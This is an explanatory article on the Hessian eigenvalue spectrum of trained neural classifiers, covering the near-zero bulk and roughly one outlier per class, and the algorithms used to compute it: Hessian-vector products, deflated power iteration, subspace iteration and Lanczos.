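# The Hessian spectrum of deep classifiers: a bulk near zero and about one large eigenvalue per class

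## What is the Hessian of a network's loss, and what do its eigenvalues show?

The Hessian of a neural network's loss is the matrix of the loss's second derivatives with respect to all the network's parameters. Its eigenvalues measure how sharply the loss curves in different directions at the current parameters. In networks trained to classify inputs, almost all of these eigenvalues are close to zero, but a few are much larger, and the number of large ones is often close to the number of classes.

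Sagun, Bottou and LeCun (2016), in *Eigenvalues of the Hessian in Deep Learning*, reported the two-part pattern in very small networks. Sagun, Evci and colleagues (2017), in *Empirical Analysis of the Hessian of Over-Parametrized Neural Networks*, linked the number of large eigenvalues to the number of classes. Other researchers have since found the pattern in many architectures. Its cause is less settled. Arjevani (2026), in a paper that deliberately reuses the 2016 title, still calls the pattern's origin an open question before proposing an answer based on symmetry.

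### The loss and its second derivatives

A classifier is a function with adjustable parameters, its weights and biases. If there are P parameters, a complete setting of them is a point θ in a P-dimensional space. For each input, the network outputs C raw scores, one per class, called logits. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by taking the exponential of each one and dividing by the sum of all the exponentials. For three classes with logits 2, 1 and 0, the probabilities are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Adding the same number to all three logits doesn't change the probabilities, because they depend only on the differences between logits.

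The cross-entropy loss on one example is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the network gives the correct class. In the case above, it is about 0.41 if the first class is correct and 2.41 if the third is. The training loss L(θ) is the average over the N training examples, so it is a single number that depends on all P parameters.

The gradient g lists the P first derivatives of L, one per parameter, and points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest. Gradient descent takes a small step in the opposite direction, replacing θ with θ − ηg, where η is the step size, or learning rate. The Hessian H is a symmetric P × P table of second derivatives. The entry in row i and column j is the rate at which the slope of L along parameter i changes as parameter j changes. For modern networks this table is enormous. Papyan (2018), in *The Full Spectrum of Deepnet Hessians at Scale*,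 studied a network with 28 million parameters, whose Hessian has about 784 trillion entries.

Gradient and Hessian together approximate the loss near θ. For a direction v of length 1 and a small distance t, the second-order Taylor expansion is

L(θ + tv) ≈ L(θ) + t·gᵀv + ½t²·vᵀHv.

The number vᵀHv is the curvature of the loss along v, as Grosse, in *Taylor Approximations*, a set of course notes on neural network training, explains. (Networks built from ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones through, have kinks where no second derivative exists. Away from the kinks the expansion holds.)

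An eigenvector of H is a direction v that the matrix only stretches or flips, so Hv = λv for some number λ, the eigenvalue. Substituting this into the expansion shows that the curvature along v is λ. A symmetric matrix of this size has P eigenvalues, with eigenvectors at right angles to one another. The curvature in any other direction is an average of the eigenvalues, each weighted by the square of the direction's component along the matching eigenvector. The largest eigenvalue, called the sharpness, is therefore the maximum upward curvature in any direction.

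A positive eigenvalue means that the loss curves upwards along its eigenvector, and a negative one means that it curves downwards. If the eigenvalue is zero, the second-order term vanishes in that direction and the loss's shape depends on higher derivatives. Grosse's example is −w⁴, which has a maximum at w = 0 even though its second derivative there is zero. A critical point, where the gradient is zero, is a local minimum if all the eigenvalues are positive and a saddle point if some are positive and some are negative.

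Training rarely ends exactly at a critical point. In their 2016 experiments on two clusters of points in the plane, Sagun and colleagues stopped with a gradient of length about 10⁻⁴ and still found small negative eigenvalues. Large negative ones are missing by then, plausibly because, as Grosse explains, the optimiser descends quickly in those directions and soon leaves the regions where such eigenvalues occur.

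### A bowl with two parameters

Take a loss with two parameters, x and y:

L = ½(100x² + 0.01y²).

The gradient is (100x, 0.01y). Differentiating again gives a Hessian with 100 and 0.01 on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so its eigenvalues are 100 along the x-axis and 0.01 along the y-axis. The minimum is at the origin, where the loss is zero.

A step of length 1 away from the minimum raises the loss to 50 along x and to 0.005 along y. These differ by a factor of 10,000, which is the ratio of the eigenvalues. Because the loss grows with the square of the distance, the distances at which it reaches 0.5 differ by a factor of only 100, with 0.1 along x and 10 along y. The contours of equal loss are therefore ellipses 100 times longer than they are wide, and the bowl is shaped like a long trench with a nearly level floor.

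Each eigenvector in this example lies along a single parameter only because of the choice of coordinates. Rotating the same bowl by 45 degrees gives a Hessian with 50.005 in both diagonal entries and 49.995 in both off-diagonal entries. The curvature along either parameter alone is now about 50, but changing the two by equal and opposite amounts barely raises the loss, because the eigenvalues are still 100 and 0.01. A flat direction in a network is usually a combination of very many weights whose effects nearly cancel, so it cannot be found from the diagonal of the Hessian alone.

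### Bulk, outliers and how to read a plot of them

The spectrum is the full set of the Hessian's eigenvalues. *Traces of Class/Cross-Class Structure Pervade Deep Learning Spectra* (Papyan, 2020) divides it into a bulk and outliers, and this account uses the same definitions. The bulk is a collection of eigenvalues that in a histogram "seemingly follows a continuous distribution". Outliers are eigenvalues "each individually isolated away from the other eigenvalues". Papyan calls these definitions somewhat informal, and they don't specify how large an eigenvalue must be to count as an outlier, or how wide the gap must be between it and the other eigenvalues.

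No fixed cutoff can define "near zero", because multiplying the loss by 1,000 makes every eigenvalue a thousand times larger without changing the network. The term has to mean small relative to the largest eigenvalues of the same matrix. Because this definition is informal, some counts depend on the reader's judgment of the plot. Papyan allows that one group of eigenvalues may appear as separate spikes in one spectrum and as a small continuous "mini-bulk" in another. In the 2018 paper, beside the spectra of the 28-million-parameter network, Papyan wrote that the number of outliers is "arguably" the number of classes.

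Researchers plot spectra as histograms or estimated densities. A histogram shows eigenvalues on the horizontal axis and the number in each narrow interval on the vertical axis. With an ordinary vertical axis, single outliers are too small to see. If 28 million eigenvalues near zero make a bar ten centimetres tall, a bar for one outlier is a few nanometres tall. A logarithmic count axis, on which each factor of ten takes up the same distance, makes both the bulk and the outliers visible. It also makes the edges of the bulk look broad and heavy, though they may hold a tiny share of the eigenvalues. For large networks, researchers usually plot an estimated density, a curve whose height gives a proportion instead of a count. Each outlier appears on it as a small rounded bump.

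The other way is to sort the eigenvalues and plot their values against their rank. Sagun and colleagues chose this form in 2017 because it shows the extent of the flatness while including every eigenvalue. The bulk appears as a long level stretch and the outliers as a short steep section at one end. If a clear jump separates them, the number of outliers is the number of points above it.

However, the jump need not come after the C-th eigenvalue. Kühn and Rosenow (2026), in *Explaining Near-Zero Hessian Eigenvalues Through Approximate Symmetries in Neural Networks*, ranked the 460 eigenvalues of a toy network with 20 inputs and three outputs, at a point where it exactly reproduces another network's outputs, and the jump came after the 63rd. Twenty further eigenvalues were exactly zero and do not appear in the plot, because a logarithmic axis cannot show zero or negative values.

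### Why anyone measured the spectrum

The oldest practical reason to look at the eigenvalues is to choose a step size. The large eigenvalue limits how big the step can be, and the small one determines how long training takes at that step size. On the bowl above, one step of gradient descent multiplies x by 1 − 100η and y by 1 − 0.01η. With η = 0.01, x reaches zero in one step, while y shrinks by a hundredth of a percent per step and needs almost 7,000 steps to halve. Raising η to 0.021 barely speeds up y, but x now changes sign and grows by a tenth at every step.

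In *Automatic Learning Rate Maximization by On-Line Estimation of the Hessian's Eigenvectors*, from the early 1990s, LeCun, Simard and Pearlmutter turned this into a rule for choosing the learning rate. They set the rate to 1 divided by the largest eigenvalue and expected training to diverge above twice that rate. In their fully connected digit-recognition network of 23,860 weights, the largest eigenvalue was between 250 and 400, depending on the initial weights, so the rule gives a rate between 0.0025 and 0.004. The predicted rates were very close to the best ones in their trials.

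Gradient descent with step size η is unstable on a quadratic when the sharpness exceeds 2/η. In *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021) give an example with eigenvalues 20 and 1, where a step size of 0.09 converges and 0.11 does not. They found that when real networks are trained on the whole training set at each step, the sharpness tends to rise until it reaches 2/η and then hovers there or slightly above. Meanwhile, the loss jitters from step to step but still falls over longer stretches. Litman (2026), in *The Origin of Edge of Stability*, proved a related result: if the loss stays bounded and the sum of the squared step lengths grows without limit, the average curvature along the steps, weighted by squared step length, must approach 2/η. With the small random batches of ordinary training, Cohen and colleagues saw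 no such fixed level, although step size and batch size still strongly affected the sharpness.

Another reason is the old idea that flat minima generalise better: a network whose loss barely changes when its weights move a little will do better on new data. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025) gives the usual arguments for this, including that a flat minimum can be stored at lower numerical precision and so has a simpler description. It also cites theory and experiments in which sharp minima generalise well.

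One difficulty with using the Hessian's eigenvalues to measure sharpness is that they can change even when the network's function does not. Suppose a network has two weights and outputs their product w₁w₂, the target is 1, and the loss is ½(w₁w₂ − 1)². At (1, 1) the loss is zero and the eigenvalues are 2 and 0. At (10, 0.1) the output and loss are the same, but the eigenvalues are 100.01 and 0. In 2017, Dinh and co-authors made the general point that rescaling a network's layers can make a minimum look arbitrarily sharp without changing the function the network computes.

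Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis (2025), in *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima*, therefore used sharpness measures that are robust to such rescaling. In their image classifiers, weight decay, data augmentation and even an optimiser designed to find flat minima often led to sharper minima than plain training, and often to better generalisation. Among the networks trained without these aids, flatter minima had a smaller gap between training and test performance. Flatness looks like a poor general proxy for quality, though it may still be useful for comparing networks trained in the same way.

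The third reason is theoretical. Newton-type methods divide the gradient's component along each eigenvector by the eigenvalue. This fails when the eigenvalue is zero and is unreliable when it is close to zero. Sagun and colleagues also argued in 2016 that convergence proofs for plain gradient descent assume a Hessian with no zero eigenvalues, so the proofs would have to be modified to apply to the spectra the group had measured.

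That overstates what the proofs require. Lee, Simchowitz and colleagues (2016), in *Gradient Descent Converges to Minimizers*, showed that gradient descent from a random start, with a small enough step, has probability zero of converging to a given strict saddle, a critical point with at least one negative eigenvalue. Any number of its other eigenvalues may be zero. To extend the result to all strict saddles together, they required the saddle points to be countable, as isolated points are. Panageas and Piliouras (2016), in *Gradient Descent Only Converges to Minimizers*, removed that condition. In the two-weight example, the minima form a curve, w₁w₂ = 1, with a zero eigenvalue at every point. The only saddle is the origin, where the eigenvalues are 1 and −1, so the flat curve of minima does not invalidate the argument.

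A critical point with zero eigenvalues and no negative ones may not be a minimum, yet gradient descent can still converge to it. The function x² + y³ has such a point at the origin. Gradient descent with a small step slowly approaches it from every nearby start with y above zero, although the loss would keep falling if y went below zero. The eigenvalues at the origin are 2 and 0, the same as those of the two-weight network at its minimum (1, 1), so eigenvalues alone don't always show whether a critical point is a minimum.

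## How does deflated power iteration find the largest eigenvalues without building the matrix?

The Hessian of Papyan's 28-million-parameter network has 784 trillion entries, which would fill roughly 3 petabytes in single precision (four bytes per number), or half that if each pair of equal entries were stored only once. A vector with one number per parameter takes up 112 megabytes. The gap widens with size, and for a language model with 7 billion parameters, the vector needs 28 gigabytes and the matrix about 200 exabytes. (*Why HVP, not full H*, a documentation page for the Hessian eigenvalue package hessian-eigenthings, gives 200 petabytes, which is a thousand times too small.) Even with the matrix in memory, a standard routine for all the eigenvalues needs a number of operations proportional to P³, where P is the number of parameters, and P³ is about 2 × 10²² for Papyan's network.

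Deflated power iteration avoids both problems because it only multiplies the Hessian H by vectors. Repeated multiplication turns almost any starting vector towards the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue. The method then subtracts that eigenpair's contribution and starts again to find the next one. It therefore needs a way to compute the product Hv for a vector v without building H.

### The Hessian-vector product

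Fix a vector v and let g be the gradient of the loss. The dot product g·v is a single number, the slope of the loss along v, and like the gradient it depends on the parameters θ. Written out, it is the sum over j of vⱼ ∂L/∂θⱼ. Differentiating it with respect to θᵢ gives the sum over j of vⱼ ∂²L/∂θᵢ∂θⱼ, which is exactly the i-th entry of Hv. So

Hv = ∇(g·v), with v held constant.

For example, the loss L = ½(3x² + 2xy + 3y²) has the gradient g = (3x + y, x + 3y) and the Hessian A = [[3, 1], [1, 3]]. With v = (1, 0), the dot product g·v is 3x + y, and its gradient is (3, 1). This is Av, the first column of A, and computing it took two gradients without building A. On a real network, the software computes g by backpropagation, keeps a record of that computation, forms the dot product with v, and backpropagates through the record.

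Pearlmutter (1993), in *Fast Exact Multiplication by the Hessian*, reached the same product from another direction. A small step of length r along v changes the gradient by rHv, plus terms of order r², so

Hv ≈ (g(θ + rv) − g(θ)) / r.

LeCun, Simard and Pearlmutter had used this approximation in their work on learning rates. It needs only gradients, but r is hard to choose. If r is too large, the neglected terms matter, and if it is too small, subtracting two nearly identical vectors loses most of the digits. Pearlmutter avoided this problem by letting r go to zero, so that Hv becomes the derivative of g(θ + rv) at r = 0, and applying the ordinary rules of differentiation to every line of the backpropagation algorithm. The result is exact apart from rounding. Computing it takes about as much work as computing a gradient, with time per example and memory both proportional to P. Pearlmutter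 credits Werbos with deriving the algorithm in 1988, as the gradient of g·v, and Møller with finding it independently.

A benchmark on ICLR Blogposts timed Hessian-vector products for a residual network and two transformers on one A100 GPU. In JAX, a product took two to three times as long as a gradient. In PyTorch 2.1, it took four to five times as long for the transformers, without compilation, which didn't yet work with some of the functions involved. Backpropagating twice also requires storing the intermediate values of the whole gradient computation, whereas differentiating forwards through that computation, as Pearlmutter did, requires storing only those of the original loss computation.

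These figures are for a single batch. For the full training loss, the software must average the products over all N examples, so each multiplication by H requires a pass over the data set. From here on, the number of these multiplications is the main measure of computation.

Researchers have returned to the older difference formula for the largest models. These models don't fit on one GPU, so engineers split the parameters across many, and PyTorch's standard mechanism for this breaks the second backward pass. In *Hessian Spectral Analysis at Foundation Model Scale*, Granziol and Juarev (2026) instead compute two ordinary gradients, at θ + εv and θ − εv, and divide their difference by 2ε. From an error analysis, they estimate that the best ε for single precision is about 10⁻³ to 10⁻², with a typical error of order 10⁻⁵. The typical error rises to about 10⁻² in bfloat16, a 16-bit format common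 in large-scale training.

On the language model Pythia-160M, Granziol and Juarev saw clear outliers for step sizes ε between 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻³. At 10⁻⁵, and also at 10⁻², which their formula would allow, the spectrum looked like that of a random matrix, with no clear separation between outliers and bulk. Missing outliers can therefore be an artefact of the step size, so using this method requires trying several values.

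### Power iteration

Power iteration starts with a random vector v of length 1 and multiplies it by the Hessian to get w = Hv. The dot product μ = v·w, called the Rayleigh quotient, is the curvature of the loss along v and the current estimate of the eigenvalue. The method then divides w by its length to get the new v, and repeats.

To see why this works, write the starting vector as a combination a₁u₁ + a₂u₂ + … + a_P u_P of the Hessian's eigenvectors, numbered so that λ₁ has the largest absolute value. Each multiplication scales every piece by its own eigenvalue. After t multiplications,

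Hᵗv = λ₁ᵗ [a₁u₁ + a₂(λ₂/λ₁)ᵗu₂ + … + a_P(λ_P/λ₁)ᵗu_P].

Every term in the brackets except a₁u₁ shrinks, the slowest by a factor of |λ₂/λ₁| per step. Dividing by the length only keeps the numbers from growing or vanishing.

The starting vector only needs a nonzero a₁, which a random vector has with probability one. In high dimensions a₁ is small, typically around 1/√P, or about 0.0002 for 28 million parameters, so the first few multiplications magnify it. The method works well at this stage when the spectrum has a few outliers far above a bulk near zero, because the millions of bulk directions fade quickly.

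The matrix A = [[3, 1], [1, 3]] has eigenvalues 4, along (1, 1)/√2, and 2, along (1, −1)/√2. Starting from (1, 0) and leaving out the rescaling, repeated multiplication by A gives (3, 1), (10, 6) and (36, 28). The ratio of the second entry to the first rises from 0 to 0.33, 0.6 and 0.78 as it approaches 1. The Rayleigh quotients of the four vectors are 3, 3.6, 3.88 and 3.97.

The unwanted part of the vector halves at each step relative to the wanted part, because λ₂/λ₁ = 2/4. The error of the eigenvalue estimate shrinks faster, from 1 to 0.4, 0.12 and 0.03, approaching a fourfold reduction per step. For any symmetric matrix, the error of the Rayleigh quotient shrinks like the square of the error of the vector. *MLRG Deep Curvature* (Granziol, Wan and colleagues, 2019) gives a corresponding bound on the eigenvalue's error after m steps, which contains the factor (λ₂/λ₁)^(2m−1).

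An eigenvalue estimate can look settled while its eigenvector is still badly wrong. Suppose the two largest eigenvalues are 1 and 0.99, the rest of the spectrum has already faded, and the current vector v lies halfway between the two eigenvectors. The Rayleigh quotient is 0.995, and the next step changes it by about 0.005 percent. The early Hessian package PyHessian stops by default when the relative change falls below 0.1 percent, judging by the version of its code in *Eigenvalues*, an example page from the newer package Curvlinops. It would stop here, with the eigenvalue off by half a percent and the eigenvector off by 45 degrees.

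A second test catches the mistake by measuring the residual, which is the length of Hv − μv. The residual is zero for a true eigenpair, so its size shows how far v is from being an eigenvector. In the example it is 0.005, well above a tolerance of 0.0001. The implementation in hessian-eigenthings' *Top-k eigenvalues* stops only when both the relative change and the relative residual are below the tolerance. The residual test matters more for studies that use the eigenvectors, for instance to project gradients onto the top subspace, than for those that report only eigenvalues.

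### Deflation

Once the iteration has found λ₁ and u₁, deflation replaces H with H − λ₁u₁u₁ᵀ. Multiplying this new matrix by u₁ gives λ₁u₁ − λ₁u₁ = 0. Multiplying it by any other eigenvector gives the same result as before, because that eigenvector is orthogonal to u₁ and the subtracted term is zero. The new matrix therefore has 0 in place of λ₁ and the same remaining eigenvalues, so power iteration on it finds λ₂.

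In the example, subtracting 4 times the outer product of (1, 1)/√2 with itself leaves [[1, −1], [−1, 1]], whose eigenvalues are 0 and 2. Multiplying this matrix by (1, 0) gives (1, −1), which is already an eigenvector, and its Rayleigh quotient is the remaining eigenvalue, 2.

The deflated matrix is as large as the Hessian and the program doesn't build it either. It computes Hv as before and then subtracts λᵢ(uᵢ·v)uᵢ for every pair found so far. For the k eigenvalues of largest absolute value, the whole procedure is:

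```
found = empty list
repeat k times:
    v = random vector of length 1
    μ_old = infinity
    repeat at most T times:
        w = Hv                        # one Hessian-vector product
        for each (λ, u) in found:
            w = w − λ (u·v) u         # deflation
        μ = v·w                       # Rayleigh quotient
        if |μ − μ_old| and ‖w − μv‖ are both below tol × |μ|:
            leave the inner loop
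        μ_old = μ
        v = w / ‖w‖
    add (μ, v) to found
```

The method computes at most kT Hessian-vector products. The subtractions take little computation by comparison, since each needs only a few operations per parameter and no data. The program also has to store the eigenvectors. For the 28-million-parameter network, ten of them occupy about 1.1 gigabytes and a thousand about 112 gigabytes.

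PyHessian uses a variant that leaves H unchanged. Before each multiplication, it removes from v any components along the eigenvectors already found. The two versions are equivalent when those eigenvectors are exact.

### What can go wrong

Power iteration finds the eigenvalue of largest absolute value, which may be negative. If a Hessian's extreme eigenvalues are 5 and −7, power iteration returns −7 first. The Rayleigh quotient gives the eigenvalue's sign, so a program can keep deflating until it has enough positive eigenvalues. If the extremes are 7 and −7, the vector alternates between two directions and never converges.

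Large negative eigenvalues are a modest problem for a fully trained classifier, since they have usually disappeared by then, but a serious one early in training. Ghorbani, Krishnan and Xiao (2019), in *An Investigation into Neural Net Optimization via Hessian Eigenvalue Density*, found that they dominate the spectrum at initialisation and disappear within the first one percent of training steps. Computing Hv + cv instead of Hv adds a constant c to every eigenvalue. If c is large enough, the most positive eigenvalue becomes the largest in magnitude, so power iteration finds it first. The shift also slows convergence because it moves the ratio of the top two eigenvalues closer to 1. If they are 5 and 4 and the lowest is −7, adding 7 changes the ratio from 4/5 to 11/12.

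Closely spaced eigenvalues are a more common difficulty for classifiers, whose outliers can be similar in size. Ten steps reduce the unwanted part of the vector a thousandfold when λ₂/λ₁ = 0.5, but the same reduction takes nearly 700 steps when λ₂/λ₁ = 0.99. Inside the bulk, the ratios are even closer to 1. Computing more eigenvalues than there are outliers therefore gives the least reliable estimates just below the gap, where they matter for counting the outliers.

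Errors in one eigenpair also affect the next. Suppose the iteration on A stops at (36, 28), with the estimate 3.97, and we deflate with that pair. The remaining matrix then has eigenvalues of about 2.06 and −0.03 instead of 2 and 0. The error is less than one percent in the largest eigenvalue but three percent in the next, mainly because the eigenvector is still seven degrees off. PyHessian's projection is slightly more accurate here and gives 2.03. In a long run of deflations, errors from all the earlier pairs carry over to the later ones, so the tolerance has to be tighter than for a single eigenvalue.

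Deflated power iteration assumes that H is the same matrix at every step. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, breaks this assumption, as does data augmentation that crops or flips images at random. Each Hessian-vector product then uses a different Hessian, so the iteration has no fixed eigenvector to converge to. Papyan trained the networks without random crops and flips and replaced dropout with batch normalisation, which rescales a layer's outputs using averages over the current batch. Batch normalisation makes the loss depend on which examples share a batch, so Ghorbani and colleagues fixed the order of the data as well as every random seed. The operators in Curvlinops' *Linear operators* check for determinism by default.

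Sampling a new minibatch for every product causes the same problem. Using one fixed minibatch gives a well-defined matrix, but that matrix is the Hessian of the batch's loss, and its largest eigenvalue tends to be larger than the full Hessian's. Let u be the unit top eigenvector of the full Hessian H, with eigenvalue λ₁. The top eigenvalue of a batch Hessian H_B is at least uᵀH_B u, and the average of uᵀH_B u over random batches is λ₁. So the top eigenvalue of a random batch's Hessian is, on average, at least λ₁, and usually above it.

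The required sample size depends on the model and data. For Pythia-160M, Granziol and Juarev saw no meaningful difference between the spectrum from about 1,000 examples and the one from thirty times as many. They tested one language model on text like its training data, so their result doesn't establish that 1,000 images would be enough for a classifier.

### Subspace iteration

Subspace iteration runs power iteration on several vectors at once. Each round multiplies the vectors by H and then re-orthogonalizes them, since otherwise they would all turn towards u₁. With C vectors, the space they span converges to the span of the top C eigenvectors, and the error shrinks by a factor of |λ_{C+1}/λ_C| per round.

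If there are exactly C outliers, this ratio compares the smallest outlier with the edge of the bulk, so gaps among the outliers no longer matter. With eigenvalues of 10 and 9.9 above a bulk that ends at 1, power iteration on a single vector would need about 700 products to separate the top two. Iterating on two vectors together finds the plane containing both eigenvectors to the same accuracy in about three rounds, or six products. Finding the two eigenvectors within that plane then requires only the eigenvectors of a 2 × 2 matrix.

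Papyan used subspace iteration for the deflation step, with C vectors and 128 rounds, before estimating the rest of the spectrum by another method. Every round takes one product per vector. The deflation therefore costs 1,280 products for ten classes and 128,000 for a thousand. (Papyan states a running time that grows with C², but the number of products grows only in proportion to C. What grows with C² is the work of making the vectors orthogonal.)

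Papyan trained the CIFAR-10 networks, which sort small photographs into ten classes, for 350 passes over the data. If a product takes as much computation as two to three gradients, 1,280 products need seven to eleven times the arithmetic of that training. The ratio of running times is lower, because products can use the largest batch that fits in memory, which was 1,024 images in Papyan's case, against 128 for training. A thousand classes would take far longer. Ghorbani and colleagues needed about 20 hours for 90 products with a ResNet-18 on ImageNet, which has more than a million images in a thousand classes. At that speed, 128,000 products would take over three years.

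Two limitations of the procedure affect how its plots should be read. It takes C as given, so returning C large eigenvalues is not evidence that there are C outliers. It also computes each eigenvalue as the length of the vector Hq, where q is the final vector and has length 1. Because a length has no sign, a large negative eigenvalue would appear among the positive ones.

### Lanczos, ghosts and the whole spectrum

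Power iteration keeps only the last vector it computes, whereas the Lanczos algorithm, from 1950, uses all of them. After m products, it finds the best approximation to the eigenvectors among all linear combinations of v, Hv, H²v and so on.

The method starts from a unit vector q₁ and needs very little extra arithmetic. Each step computes w = Hqⱼ, records αⱼ = qⱼ·w, and subtracts from w its components along qⱼ and the previous vector qⱼ₋₁. The length of the remaining vector is βⱼ, and dividing the vector by βⱼ gives qⱼ₊₁. After m steps, the α's form the diagonal of a small m × m matrix T, and the β's fill the entries on either side of the diagonal. The eigenvalues of T approximate some of the Hessian's, and a standard routine computes them quickly.

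On the 2 × 2 example, starting again from (1, 0), the first product gives (3, 1), so α₁ = 3, β₁ = 1 and q₂ = (0, 1). The second gives (1, 3), so α₂ = 3. T is then [[3, 1], [1, 3]], the original matrix, with eigenvalues 4 and 2. Two products have given both eigenvalues exactly, whereas power iteration after two products had reached 3.6 for the larger one. In two dimensions this is bound to happen, but the advantage persists in large ones. Granziol and colleagues reproduce a textbook comparison of how the error bound for the largest eigenvalue shrinks under each method:

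| λ₁/λ₂ | Power iteration, 10 steps | Lanczos, 10 steps | Power iteration, 20 steps | Lanczos, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 7 × 10⁻⁴ | 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 2 × 10⁻⁷ | 7 × 10⁻²² |
| 1.1 | 0.18 | 6 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.03 | 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| 1.01 | 0.84 | 0.10 | 0.69 | 0.002 |

The numbers are only the gap-dependent factors in the bounds, so they show rates, not actual errors. Curvlinops provides a direct test on a toy network with 88 parameters, whose top three eigenvalues are 1.494, 1.428 and 1.411. SciPy's `eigsh`, a Lanczos-type routine, matched the exact values. PyHessian's power iteration needed more matrix-vector products than `eigsh`, even though its answers were only checked to within two percent.

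Running m Lanczos steps produces a matrix T whose m eigenvalues spread over the whole range of the Hessian's spectrum. Only those near the ends of the spectrum are likely to be individually accurate, so Granziol and colleagues warn against treating the m eigenvalues of T as the m largest eigenvalues of the Hessian.

Because of rounding errors, anyone counting outliers from raw Lanczos output could count the same one several times. In exact arithmetic the vectors q₁, q₂, … are all orthogonal, although each step explicitly subtracts only two components. In floating-point arithmetic they gradually lose orthogonality, and the algorithm finds the same eigenvalues again. T then contains several copies of them, which numerical analysts call ghosts. An exact Lanczos run returns at most one copy of each eigenvalue, even if the matrix has several, so repeated values in T are not evidence that the Hessian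 has repeated eigenvalues.

Making each new vector orthogonal to all the earlier ones prevents these ghosts, but it requires storing every vector, and 90 vectors for a network of 28 million parameters take up about 10 gigabytes. Ghorbani and colleagues used this method. Papyan stored only three vectors at a time and accepted the ghosts, and found that on synthetic matrices this still approximated the overall shape of the spectrum well.

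Papyan also gives running time as a reason for leaving out reorthogonalisation, estimating that it multiplies the total by the number of steps. The operation count in Granziol and colleagues' paper doesn't support that. Full reorthogonalisation adds work proportional to m²P, while the Hessian-vector products take work proportional to mNP. With m = 90 steps and N = 50,000 training images, the extra work is a fraction of a percent, and the main constraint is memory rather than running time.

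Lanczos can also estimate the density of the entire spectrum, including the bulk, with a technique called stochastic Lanczos quadrature. If v is a random unit vector, its squared component along each eigenvector is 1/P on average, so for any function f, the average of vᵀf(H)v over random v is the mean of f over all P eigenvalues. When f is a narrow bell curve centred on a value t, that mean is the smoothed density of eigenvalues at t. A Lanczos run started from v approximates vᵀf(H)v well by a weighted sum of f at m points. The points are the eigenvalues of T, and the weights are the squared first entries of T's eigenvectors. The sum is exact when f is a polynomial of degree at most 2m − 1. The estimated density is the sum of m bell curves centred on those points with those weights, averaged over a few random starts.

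Ghorbani and colleagues checked their estimated spectrum on a digit classifier with 15,910 parameters, small enough for an exact calculation. With 90 steps and ten random starts, the area between the estimated and exact curves was 0.0012, where the area under each curve is 1. A method based on Chebyshev polynomials failed to reproduce the spectrum with the same number of Hessian-vector products. On ten P100 GPUs, 90 steps took about an hour for a CIFAR-10 network and about three days for Inception V3, which has 27 million parameters, on ImageNet.

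Lanczos is better suited to estimating the bulk than to counting outliers. A single eigenvalue among 28 million has an average weight of 1/28,000,000, but with one random start the actual weight can easily be several times larger or smaller. The height of a small bump therefore doesn't reliably show whether it contains one eigenvalue or two. Papyan's two-stage procedure avoids this problem by finding the top C eigenvalues individually and using Lanczos, with 128 steps and one random start, only for the rest. In a ResNet-18 trained on handwritten digits, the individually computed eigenvalues lined up with the bumps in a plain Lanczos estimate, and removing them gave a sharper picture of the bulk.

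Estimates for the largest models are still rough. Granziol and Juarev applied the method to OpenAI's open-weight model with 120 billion parameters, using ten steps and no reorthogonalisation. With ten steps, the plotted spectrum can have at most ten bumps, and they describe it as only indicative. It did show extremely large negative eigenvalues, which would make plain power iteration return the most negative eigenvalue instead of the largest positive one. The Hessian-vector products still take most of the time. For a 32-billion-parameter model, one product on a batch of 80 sequences took about 22 seconds on eight GPUs, and in tests on smaller models the rest of the Lanczos step added less than two percent.

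### Software in 2026

Researchers rarely need to write these algorithms themselves. In October 2018, Noah Golmant, Zhewei Yao, Amir Gholami, Michael Mahoney and Joseph Gonzalez released pytorch-hessian-eigenthings, a package from Berkeley's RISELab. Given a PyTorch model, a data set and a loss, the original version returned only the top eigenvalues and eigenvectors, which it computed by power iteration with deflation. The deflation routine came from HessianFlow, the code that Yao, Gholami, Mahoney and two others had written for a 2018 study of large-batch training.

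Golmant rewrote the package in 2026. Version 1.0, an alpha release as of May, removes the old interface, so old scripts need version 0.0.2. It takes ideas from PyHessian, Curvlinops and HessFormer, a tool for the Hessians of large language models. Besides the Hessian, it handles the Gauss-Newton term, which has no negative eigenvalues and so avoids the sign problem. It also offers Lanczos and estimates of the eigenvalue density and the trace, the sum of all the eigenvalues. Users can choose between exact products and finite differences.

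The hessian-eigenthings documentation, in *Numerical stability*, gives single precision as the default for models up to about a billion parameters, and recommends double precision for validation and for papers that quote eigenvalues to six or more digits. With bfloat16, noise of about one percent in each Hessian-vector product limits the accuracy of any individual eigenvalue. Lanczos reorthogonalises by default only in runs of up to 50 steps, and the documentation recommends switching this on for longer runs when many eigenvalues nearly coincide.

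Curvlinops instead passes the Hessian to SciPy, Python's standard numerical library, as an object that can multiply vectors. It does the multiplications in PyTorch over the whole data set, and SciPy's existing routines, such as `eigsh`, use the results to compute the largest eigenvalues.

The hessian-eigenthings package helped to popularise deflated power iteration, but its documentation now calls Lanczos "almost always preferable" for the top eigenvalues. It recommends power iteration mostly as a baseline, or for models so large that the Lanczos vectors don't fit in memory.

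## What have the measurements found, from small networks to large ones?

In 2016, Sagun, Bottou and LeCun computed the first full spectra of trained classifiers. Their networks were small enough that they could build the whole Hessian and compute every eigenvalue, without Lanczos estimates. Later groups studied networks thousands of times larger, for which they could compute a few eigenvalues individually and only estimate the rest. Outliers can be counted in an exact spectrum, but a network with a few hundred parameters may not behave like one with 28 million. The estimates come from realistic networks, but they blur neighbouring eigenvalues. Both kinds of measurement found a bulk and outliers, but they agree less well on how many outliers there are.

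### Two clusters and a thousand digits

Sagun, Bottou and LeCun began with 1,000 MNIST images of handwritten digits, each 28 pixels square. They trained networks with two hidden layers of equal width, using all the images at every step. With ten units in each layer, the network has 8,070 parameters. After training, almost all the Hessian's eigenvalues were at or very near zero, and widening the layers increased the concentration there.

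Replacing the digit images with random patterns, while keeping the same architecture, produced a very different spectrum, both at the random starting weights and after training. The spectrum therefore depends on the data, but this comparison does not show which feature of the data is responsible.

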